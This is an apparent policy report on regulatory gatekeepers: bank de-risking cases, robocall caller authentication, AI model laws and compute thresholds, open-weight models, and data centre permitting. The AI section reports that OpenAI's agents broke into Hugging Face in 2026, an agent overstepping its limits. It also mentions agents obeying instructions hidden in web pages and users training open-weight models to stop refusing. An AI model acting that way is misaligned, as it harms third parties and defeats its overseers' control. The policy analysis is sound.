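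The legal news site JD Supra reports that an internal Justice Department review in 2015 found that the department's lawyers had not committed misconduct by improperly targeting such businesses. But the trade newspaper American Banker reports that, according to internal memos, officials didn't think it was their problem if lawful lenders lost their banks. Both can be true, because lawyers who target only fraud can still frighten banks away from honest lenders. It is expensive for a bank to tell honest lenders from fraudulent ones, and answering one subpoena may cost more than the bank earns from the customer.

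There is no good count of the lawful businesses that lost accounts because of Operation Choke Point, or of the fraud it prevented. American Banker noted in December 2014 that after nearly two years the Justice Department had accused only one bank of facilitating consumer fraud. Two California banks settled similar cases in 2015. The department declared the operation over in August 2017. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders and conceded that some of its employees had acted against its policies.

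### What the courts forbid

Two American cases limit how far officials can go in pressuring intermediaries. Backpage was a website for classified advertisements, many of them for sex. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, demanding that they stop letting people use their cards to buy Backpage advertisements, and mentioned the law against money laundering. Both companies cut Backpage off within days.

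In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered Sheriff Dart to stop pressuring card companies over their dealings with Backpage. Judge Richard Posner wrote that an official who threatens to use government power to suppress lawful speech violates the First Amendment, even if the official never carries out the threat. Dart was free to criticise Backpage, but he had no authority over the card companies' dealings with it, and his letter to them read like an order.

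Dart may well have been right about the site. Federal authorities shut Backpage down in April 2018, and its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. Prosecution was years slower than Dart's letter, but it required the government to prove its case.

The Supreme Court took up the same question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, claimed that she had told executives at the Lloyd's insurance market that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent public letters urging banks and insurers to consider the risk to their reputations of dealing with such groups.

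All nine justices agreed that Vullo violated the First Amendment if, as the NRA alleged, she used her power to punish its speech through the companies it relied on. Officials may try to persuade, and Vullo could punish real breaches of insurance law, which the NRA's insurance partners had committed. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. In July 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was still immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

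These cases protect speech, so they would help a publisher or a campaign group much more than a payday lender. They also restrain only the government.

### Adult games and fair banking

In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, published an open letter asking card networks and payment processors to stop serving online game shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Valve, which owns Steam, the largest shop for computer games, removed many adult titles and added a rule against content that broke its payment partners' standards. A smaller shop, itch.io, feared losing its ability to take payments and hid all its adult games from search, including many unrelated to the complaint. It later restored the free ones to search.

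Mastercard denied that it had reviewed any game or required any restriction, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken only to the processors and their banks, which had rejected Valve's position and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage Mastercard's brand. With five or more parties in the chain, each could say someone else had made the decision. A developer whose lawful game disappeared had nobody to appeal to, and could not rely on *Backpage v. Dart* because no official had made a threat.

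President Trump signed an order on "fair banking" that August. It cited Operation Choke Point and told bank regulators to stop criticising banks over "reputation risk", the idea that a customer's unpopularity can harm a bank. It also told them to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise those banks where appropriate. In October two regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule against using reputation risk. In December the comptroller's office reported that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, including oil, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment.

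Removing reputation risk takes away the vaguest reason examiners had for pressuring a bank. But the order relies on the same supervisors, with the same discretion, to find offending banks, now to make banks keep customers. A bank could reasonably fear trouble for closing an account it honestly suspected of fraud, especially if the customer had political friends. In January 2026 Trump personally sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies.

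The proposed rule covers what regulators may ask of banks. It would not have helped the game developers, because a card network could still enforce its own rule against brand damage.

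## Caller authentication on the telephone network

Phone scammers need a carrier, a company that puts their calls onto the telephone network. Many use robocalls, which are automatically dialed calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Some robocalls are useful, such as a school's notice of a snow closure, and American law has long prohibited most of the harmful ones. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most robocalls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans spoofing, or displaying a false number, if the caller intends to defraud or cause harm.

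These laws were hard to enforce against the callers. Internet calling lets someone abroad cheaply dial thousands of American phones and switch to new numbers when people block the old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that the FCC, which regulates phone carriers as well as radio, can impose fines but has to ask the Justice Department to collect them. The department actively pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. In 2024 it won a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped deliver billions of illegal robocalls, but the company couldn't pay.

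Kraakman argues for gatekeepers when penalties fail to deter, as they did here. A caller can disappear, but every call to an American phone has to go through a carrier that the FCC can find.

### How a carrier signs a call

In the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019, Congress gave the FCC 18 months to require carriers to authenticate caller ID at no extra charge to consumers, according to the law firm Orrick (2020). Congress also told the FCC to give banks and other callers effective redress if a carrier blocked their calls by mistake. Large carriers had to comply by 30 June 2021, and some small ones had until June 2023.

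The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, a strained acronym for two sets of technical standards. Suppose a dentist's office in Ohio calls a patient:

1. The office's carrier, known as the originating carrier, considers what it knows about the office and the number, and chooses one of three levels of assurance.
2. It puts the number and the level into a small digital record, and signs the record with a private key that only it should hold.
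3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The patient's carrier uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.
5. The patient's carrier combines the result with other evidence, such as calling patterns, and decides whether to deliver the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, sets out what the levels mean:

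- **A:** the originating carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** it knows its customer but hasn't verified the link to the number.
- **C:** it can't vouch for either. A carrier that receives a call from abroad and passes it into the American network uses this level.

A carrier needs a digital certificate to sign calls, and it needs a token to get the certificate. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules for tokens. To get one, a carrier must have a revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and an entry in an FCC database, but nobody has to check that it is a genuine business.

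Until recently, a carrier could also have its calls signed with another firm's certificate, which hid which carrier was responsible for them. The FCC ended that practice in a 2024 order. STI-GA (2026) counted more than 1,900 participating carriers, over 550 of which joined in 2025.

### Cutting off a carrier

The FCC's strongest sanction is removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Every carrier must file an entry that describes its business and how it fights illegal robocalls, and other carriers may accept calls only from those listed. Removal therefore cuts a carrier off from the American phone network. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) removed 14 companies and gave all other carriers two days to start blocking those companies' traffic.

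In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 carriers to correct their entries or explain why they should stay listed. In August 2025 it removed over 1,200 of them, its largest removal. A removed carrier now needs the approval of two FCC bureaus to return.

When STI-GA compared the FCC's list of more than 2,000 removed carriers with its own records, it found only 52 that might hold tokens. Some had a second entry under an affiliate's name, and some corrected their filings and came back quickly. By the end of 2025, only seven carriers had lost their tokens because of the removals. Most of the removed companies were therefore not signing calls in their own names, and the FCC hasn't shown how much illegal traffic they carried.

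Removal also harms innocent customers, because other carriers must block all of a removed carrier's calls. The 14 companies removed in September 2026 had failed to fix defective filings, which is much easier for the FCC to prove than complicity in fraud. But a small business using one of them for phone service would have had to find another carrier within days.

### How many calls arrive signed

More than five years after the first deadline, 54.8% of calls arrive with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). This is the highest share the company has recorded. TransNexus sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls, and its figure covers calls that its customers received from other carriers.

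Signing rates vary widely around the average. TNS (2026), another seller of robocall protection, reports that the seven largest carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange with other carriers, while the rest sign about 20%.

Part of the gap comes from old equipment. A call's signature can only travel over networks that handle calls as internet data, and parts of the American network still use older switches. If a call crosses one of these switches on its way between two modern networks, it loses its signature, and the receiving carrier can't tell it from a call that nobody signed. The TRACED Act exempts these older parts of the network for as long as they can't carry signatures, which gives carriers that profit from bad traffic a reason not to modernise.

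Other carriers resell service on someone else's equipment and have nothing to install the system on. In October 2025, CBS News reported a finding by the consumer group U.S. PIRG that only 44% of phone companies had completely installed the required software, down from 47% in 2024. One reason to be careful with this figure is that some of the remaining companies had no duty to install it.

### Robocalls with valid signatures

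Calls with a higher level of assurance are less likely to be robocalls. TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-level calls as robocalls in August 2026, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. But A-level calls are much more common than the others, and multiplying these rates by the share of calls at each level suggests that about two in five signed robocalls carried an A. A receiving carrier would let those robocalls through if it trusted every A-level call. Blocking every C-level call would mostly block calls that weren't robocalls.

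Faked numbers are a more direct test, because the system exists to stop them. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 carried an A attestation. The American Bankers Association looked at 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B.

Carriers make some of these errors in good faith. A company may get its phone numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, so the carrier that signs the call can't tell from its own records whether the number belongs to the customer. When calls come through a reseller, the originating carrier may know only the reseller and not the person making the call. The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as proof of the right to use a number, and some accept very little.

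Some carriers have a motive to be careless because they earn money from the volume of calls they carry. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026) accuses some of ignoring robocalls because it is profitable. TransNexus found that the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A, the highest attestation level, to 71% of those calls in August.

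The conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. Spam sellers relied on a similarly small group of banks, which made the banks a good control point because sellers struggled to find new ones. Carriers seem easier to replace, since their owners can set up another company and apply for another token.

STI-GA could make this harder, but it has been reluctant to expel anyone for false signatures. It told FCC staff that, apart from cases where the FCC had already acted, it had permanently revoked tokens only from carriers that hadn't paid their fees or supplied revenue data. Carriers that faced complaints about their signatures all fixed the problem, some after temporarily losing their tokens. This reluctance is predictable when an industry body polices the firms that fund it, although STI-GA also has reason to fear cutting off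 an honest carrier by mistake.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed that every carrier vet the carriers it takes calls from. Each carrier would have to collect proof of a real business address, the names of major owners and any record of recent investigations. STI-GA would run the same checks before issuing a token. The FCC chose stricter rules for vetting carriers than for vetting callers, partly because there are far fewer carriers. Its database had 10,872 entries in April 2026, while Americans had 471 million phone connections in mid-2024.

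The FCC has also begun to restrict the supply of phone numbers. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting American numbers directly, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

### What happened to the number of robocalls

Americans receive almost as many robocalls as they did before the TRACED Act took effect. YouMail, a company that makes a call-blocking app, estimated about 58.5 billion in 2019, or 4.9 billion a month. The estimate fell to about 3.8 billion a month in 2020, but that year is a poor baseline because the pandemic closed many call centres. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports between 50 and 55 billion a year since then, with 52.5 billion in 2025, or 4.4 billion a month.

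The newest figures are a little better. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that YouMail counted 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, the most in a year, but the total for the previous 12 months was 48.7 billion, the lowest for any such period since September 2022. The monthly count had hit a multi-year low in October 2025, two months after the FCC removed the 1,200 carriers, and then rose by more than 15%. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a common pattern, in which calls fall after a crackdown and rebound as callers find a way around it. The timing is consistent with that pattern but doesn't show that the removals caused the fall.

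The mix of calls has worsened. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a U.S. PIRG report (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), found that spam robocalls had reached a six-year high. They averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024, according to the Independent's coverage of the report (Keane, 2025).

These numbers don't prove that caller authentication failed. About half of the robocalls in July 2026 were neither telemarketing nor suspected scams, and a system that makes people trust their phones again might well lead to more appointment reminders. Dialling and voice cloning were also getting cheaper, and nobody knows how many illegal calls there would have been without the system. The system checks numbers, so a robocaller who uses a number honestly can pass. Two trade groups, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), point out that in 2022 the FCC decided to judge the system by how well it authenticates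 caller ID.

On that narrower test the record is still mixed, because many calls arrive unsigned and many faked numbers get an A-level attestation. There are also signs that impostors are moving to other channels. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, and those impostors most often made contact by automated text message, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover.

### The New Hampshire call

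On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to stay home and save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician to make the recording. The rival's campaign denied knowing about it.

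The authorities used four different levers:

| Lever | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | A cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the 1991 Act |
| FCC settlement with Lingo Telecom, the originating carrier | August 2024 | $1 million and stricter checks on customers |
| FCC fine on Kramer | September 2024 | $6 million for faking the number |
| New Hampshire's criminal case against Kramer | June 2025 | A jury acquitted him |

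The ruling took only 18 days and applied nationwide. It made clear that callers need consent to use a cloned voice, but it had little bearing on Kramer's case because the FCC fined him under the 2009 law on spoofing, which would also have applied if he had hired an impressionist. The FCC also has trouble collecting this kind of fine.

The criminal charges carried the heaviest potential penalty, but the prosecution failed for reasons unrelated to technology. New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it, and that Biden wasn't a candidate in it because his name wasn't on the ballot.

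Lingo had given 3,978 of the calls an A-level attestation because its customer certified that it had a right to the numbers, which Lingo hadn't checked. The settlement came to about $250 for each of those calls, many times what a carrier earns from one. Lingo also agreed to give an A only when it had supplied the number to the caller. It had good reason to settle, because it had an American business to protect and couldn't operate without the FCC's goodwill.

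The settlement probably did the most to prevent similar calls, since it changed how a carrier treats all its customers and the FCC drew on it for its 2026 proposals. But it applied to only one carrier and, like the other three measures, came after the vote. Tracing the calls was quicker, and by 6 February the state's attorney general had traced them to Lingo and to the Texas company that sent them.

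### What a signature establishes

A valid signature shows which carrier vouches for a call and how much that carrier claims to know about its customer. If the call is fraudulent, investigators can go straight to that carrier instead of asking each company along the route where it got the call. For a call from abroad, they may be able to trace it only to the American carrier that let it into the country.

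The signature doesn't identify the caller to the person who answers. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges this and proposes that consumers also get a verified name. A name would help people recognise their own bank, but a scammer can register a company, rent numbers for it and pay the phone bill. The scammer's calls would then correctly receive an A attestation, and the person who answered would still have to judge whether the caller was honest. A website would have to make the same judgement about an AI agent that carried a valid identifier.

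## Direct regulation of AI models

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws that put safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Any infrastructure rule for AI agents has to be judged by what it would add to these laws.

The laws regulate the model an agent runs on, since a safer model should make for safer agents, whoever builds them. They mostly determine which models are powerful enough to regulate by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) the developer used in training. The two main thresholds are 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) and 10^26.

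### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

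California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy such a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the report's required contents, which include the model's intended uses and a way for users to contact the developer. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not punish employees for whistleblowing.

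SB 53 places further duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their own models internally, according to a copy of the bill text from the law firm Sidley. This is one of the few duties that apply before a model's release.

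New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by that date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general set up a team in November to enforce the act.

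| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Over 10^25 for the strictest duties | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue needed for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

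Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

The fines differ far more than the duties do. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined about $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million in California, or 0.01% of its revenue. A fine that small has to deter companies mainly through bad publicity, but incident reports in both California and New York are exempt from public records law, according to Sidley's copy of the bill and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

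### The case for regulating developers

Supporters of these laws start from the fact that developers know the most about their models. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) writes that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. Ziosi recommends trusting companies to design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving the government the power to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also backs mandatory transparency as a starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

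A developer can also fix a fault for every user at once, an advantage that vehicle standards shared. If a company discovers that agents running on its model will obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, it can retrain the model or add a filter on its own servers. Every customer then gets the fix, including those who never heard of the problem. Without it, each website, bank and employer would have to protect itself.

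Finally, developers are easy to find. The companies that can afford to train the largest models have offices, revenue and reputations to protect. Penalties are more likely to deter them than to deter an anonymous fraudster, so Kraakman's argument for gatekeepers is weaker in their case.

The weak point in this case is that regulators depend on the companies for information. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Independent audits, as in Illinois, are another answer, although auditors paid by the developers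 would have the conflict of interest that Tuch describes in other gatekeepers.

### The first test

Regulators in Europe and California reacted very differently when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and told the EU's AI Office about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also had incidents, how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The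 open letter urged the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The best evidence so far that the laws work is fairly modest. The Commission got answers from identifiable companies within weeks of gaining its powers. But OpenAI also disclosed the break-in publicly, so it is unclear whether the company would have told the regulator without a legal duty.

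California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of SB 53's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only compromises computers will usually fall outside them. The definitions in New York's RAISE Act are similar. According to Bot Mutiny, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk means more than fifty people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The act probably wouldn't have covered the break-in either, had it been in force.

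Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one was hurt. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down and cloud firms to check certain customers.

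OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals, which is one reason to read the request with some caution.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes him accusing the company of making AI agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately ..." users. The reporting duty had missed the incident, but the state could still sue because it knew which company was responsible for the agents. If an anonymous person's agent had done the same thing, there might have been no defendant.

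### Computing thresholds

A computing threshold is attractive because a developer can work out before training begins whether a model will cross it, and because it spares small companies and universities from rules meant for the largest developers. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and in December 2026 one of the leading developers published evidence that it measures this poorly.

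In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and adds that Anthropic has confirmed that the count includes the later stages of training.

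A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model in California or New York, so its developer doesn't have to issue a transparency report for it or report incidents involving it. This is true whatever the developer's revenue, because the $500 million test only separates large frontier developers from small ones, and a company has to have trained a frontier model to count as either. In the EU, the same model is at five times the compute threshold, so its developer has the strictest duties. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

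Anthropic is very likely still covered by the American state laws. A reply to the LessWrong post points out that the statement is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It then has to publish a safety framework, but the framework only has to address its frontier models, which can leave out many of the models its customers use for their agents.

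Since June, Anthropic has proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute for large developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). California's narrow definition of an incident would probably have excluded it anyway. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

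Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and fall below the American threshold the year after. Cutting the threshold tenfold would make up for a little over three years of that progress. McCandlish also expects AI to speed up research on algorithms, which would shorten that time. California's technology department can recommend new definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but the legislature would still have to change the law quickly enough.

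Lawmakers could instead regulate models by capability, which is harder to measure. Kaplan discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, or how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He shares loss figures as a possible basis for companies to pace their own development, and lists drawbacks. One difficulty is that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve problems. That stage makes models much more useful as agents, so a limit based on loss alone could miss much of the risk.

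### Open-weight models

Direct rules depend on the developer continuing to control the model, and a developer that publishes the model's weights gives up that control. It can release a corrected version, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Users can also change those copies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with modest technical skill can train an open-weight model to stop refusing. In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so this rule will almost never apply to the people who do it. No one keeps a register of people who have downloaded a model, as states do for car owners.

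The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models in December 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. These comparisons rely on benchmark scores and leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

The lag gives a warning period. With a six-month lag, if a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January, people can expect to run something similar on their own machines by July. Rules on closed models can delay a harmful use by that long and reveal what is coming, but they can't prevent it permanently. Faster progress doesn't lengthen the delay, but it means that a lag of the same length covers a wider gap in ability and ends with the arrival of a greater ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its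 index of model ability grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

Governments could forbid the release of weights for models above some level of capability. That would stop domestic developers from publishing them, but it would also end lawful uses, such as hospitals running a model on their own computers to keep patient records private. A developer in a country without such a rule could still publish. The EU can order a model off its market, which would stop European companies from selling products based on it but wouldn't remove copies from people's laptops.

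### Tools, accounts and permissions

Much of the harm an agent can do depends on what its user connects it to. Suppose two companies use the same model. One puts it in a chat window to answer questions about holiday allowances. The other gives it an email account, a company credit card and permission to run code without approval. A mistake at the first company produces a wrong answer, but at the second it could empty the company's account. The developer tested the model, probably before either company had decided how to use it.

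Deliberate misuse raises the same difficulty. A fraudster might ask an agent to write 3,000 invoices and send them to small businesses that owe nothing. Writing an invoice is a legitimate task, so a model that refused would be useless to honest companies that need invoices written. The fraud lies in the list of recipients and the bank account that collects the money, and the developer may see neither. The email provider and the bank are better placed to notice the scheme.

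American law partly recognises this by limiting the developer's responsibility. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion is fair to developers, but it leaves a gap unless another law covers whoever supplied the software or granted the permissions.

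The effects of these gaps multiply. In another example with invented numbers, 75 of 100 harmful uses of agents run on models that a developer hosts. If two-thirds of those use models above the computing threshold, the law covers 50. In this example, the model's own behaviour causes the harm in half of these and the user's choice of tools and permissions causes it in the rest, so a duty to build safer models can affect 25. If that duty halves the harm from those 25, it prevents about 12 of the original 100, a third of the 35 in the opening section's example. Lowering the threshold to cover all hosted models would raise the figure to about 19.

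Developers can narrow the gap themselves. Many of them sell the finished agent as well as the model, so they decide whether it asks before spending money, and they can suspend customers who misuse it. The EU also regulates some uses of AI directly. From December 2027, certain organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets credit, will have to assess the effects on people's rights. These rules depend on the purpose of the system, so an agent that shops or sends emails for its owner will usually fall outside them. In November 2026, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its future work.

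## Electricity and building permits for AI data centres

A law on AI developers is much less effective once other people run the model. But running it still takes chips, and most of the best chips are in large data centres that can't open without electricity and permits. Grid operators, environmental agencies and town councils grant most of these. Few of them have any expertise in AI, but in 2026 they have significantly affected how fast AI companies can add computing power.

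### What a data centre needs before it opens

Randolph (2026) explains in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* that nearly all the electricity that reaches a data centre's computers turns into heat, so the building also needs fans, pumps and chillers, and sometimes a lot of water. A site that draws 50 megawatts (MW) can use as much power as tens of thousands of homes, so the utility may have to build new equipment to serve it. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, 50 MW would run about 39,000 high-end chips, not counting the power needed for cooling.

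A developer usually needs the local government's approval to build and a utility's agreement to connect to the grid. Most sites also keep diesel generators for backup, which can require a state air permit, and construction may need state approval for its effects on wetlands or stormwater. Refusal of any required approval can stop the project.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives typical building times of 12 to 18 months, and Latitude Media (2026) reports that a large site usually starts drawing power more than a year after getting its permits. Refusing a permit in December 2026 would therefore mostly affect the computing power available in 2028.

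S&P Global forecasts that American data centres will need 82.3 gigawatts (GW) from utilities in 2026, up 28% from 2025. The forecast covers all data centres, including those used for streaming or banking, but AI accounts for much of the growth.

### New York's pause

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first American state to pause large data centres statewide. In Executive Order 62, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's environmental department to stop processing discretionary permits for any data centre that uses, or could use, 50 MW or more, unless the application was already complete.

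Under New York's order, local governments can still issue permits, so a project that needs no discretionary approval from the environmental department may be able to go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported a pause of up to a year, but Davis Wright Tremaine says the order ties the pause to an environmental review and sets no deadline for finishing it. The law firm also thinks it is unsettled whether a governor can suspend permits this way.

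New York paused the permits because of concern about its electricity grid. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that by May nearly 12 GW of data centres were waiting to connect to the state's grid, more than 8 GW of which had joined the queue in 2025. The review will examine energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The state will also consider making data centres pay in advance towards grid improvements.

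Nothing in that list concerns what the computers do. The order's exemptions come closest, since they cover sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's research consortium, Empire AI. A hospital's data centre can go ahead, but a commercial one that would rent computing power to hospitals can't.

The state legislature had already passed a broader bill on 4 June. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill's one-year pause on state permits for new data centres of 20 MW or more. A developer could avoid the governor's order, but not the bill, by planning a 45 MW site. The bill exempts projects already under construction, whereas the order exempts those whose applications were complete. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, the bill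 would also permanently require large new sites to pay for benefits to surrounding communities, and builders to use American iron and steel.

The bill had not become law by early December. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*, reported that it was on its way to the governor and that many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign it.

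### Maine, Texas and the counties

Maine nearly became the first state to bar permits for data centres. Its legislature voted to do so until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for one project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). Capacity controls often have this problem because they apply regardless of what a project is for or whether anyone objects to it.

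Local governments have done most of the blocking. Brookings counted at least 100 that had approved pauses by late July. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In one week in September, eight more places approved pauses and Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban (Urbano, 2026, *Data Centers*). Governors can also act informally. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, asked the state environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD calls a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

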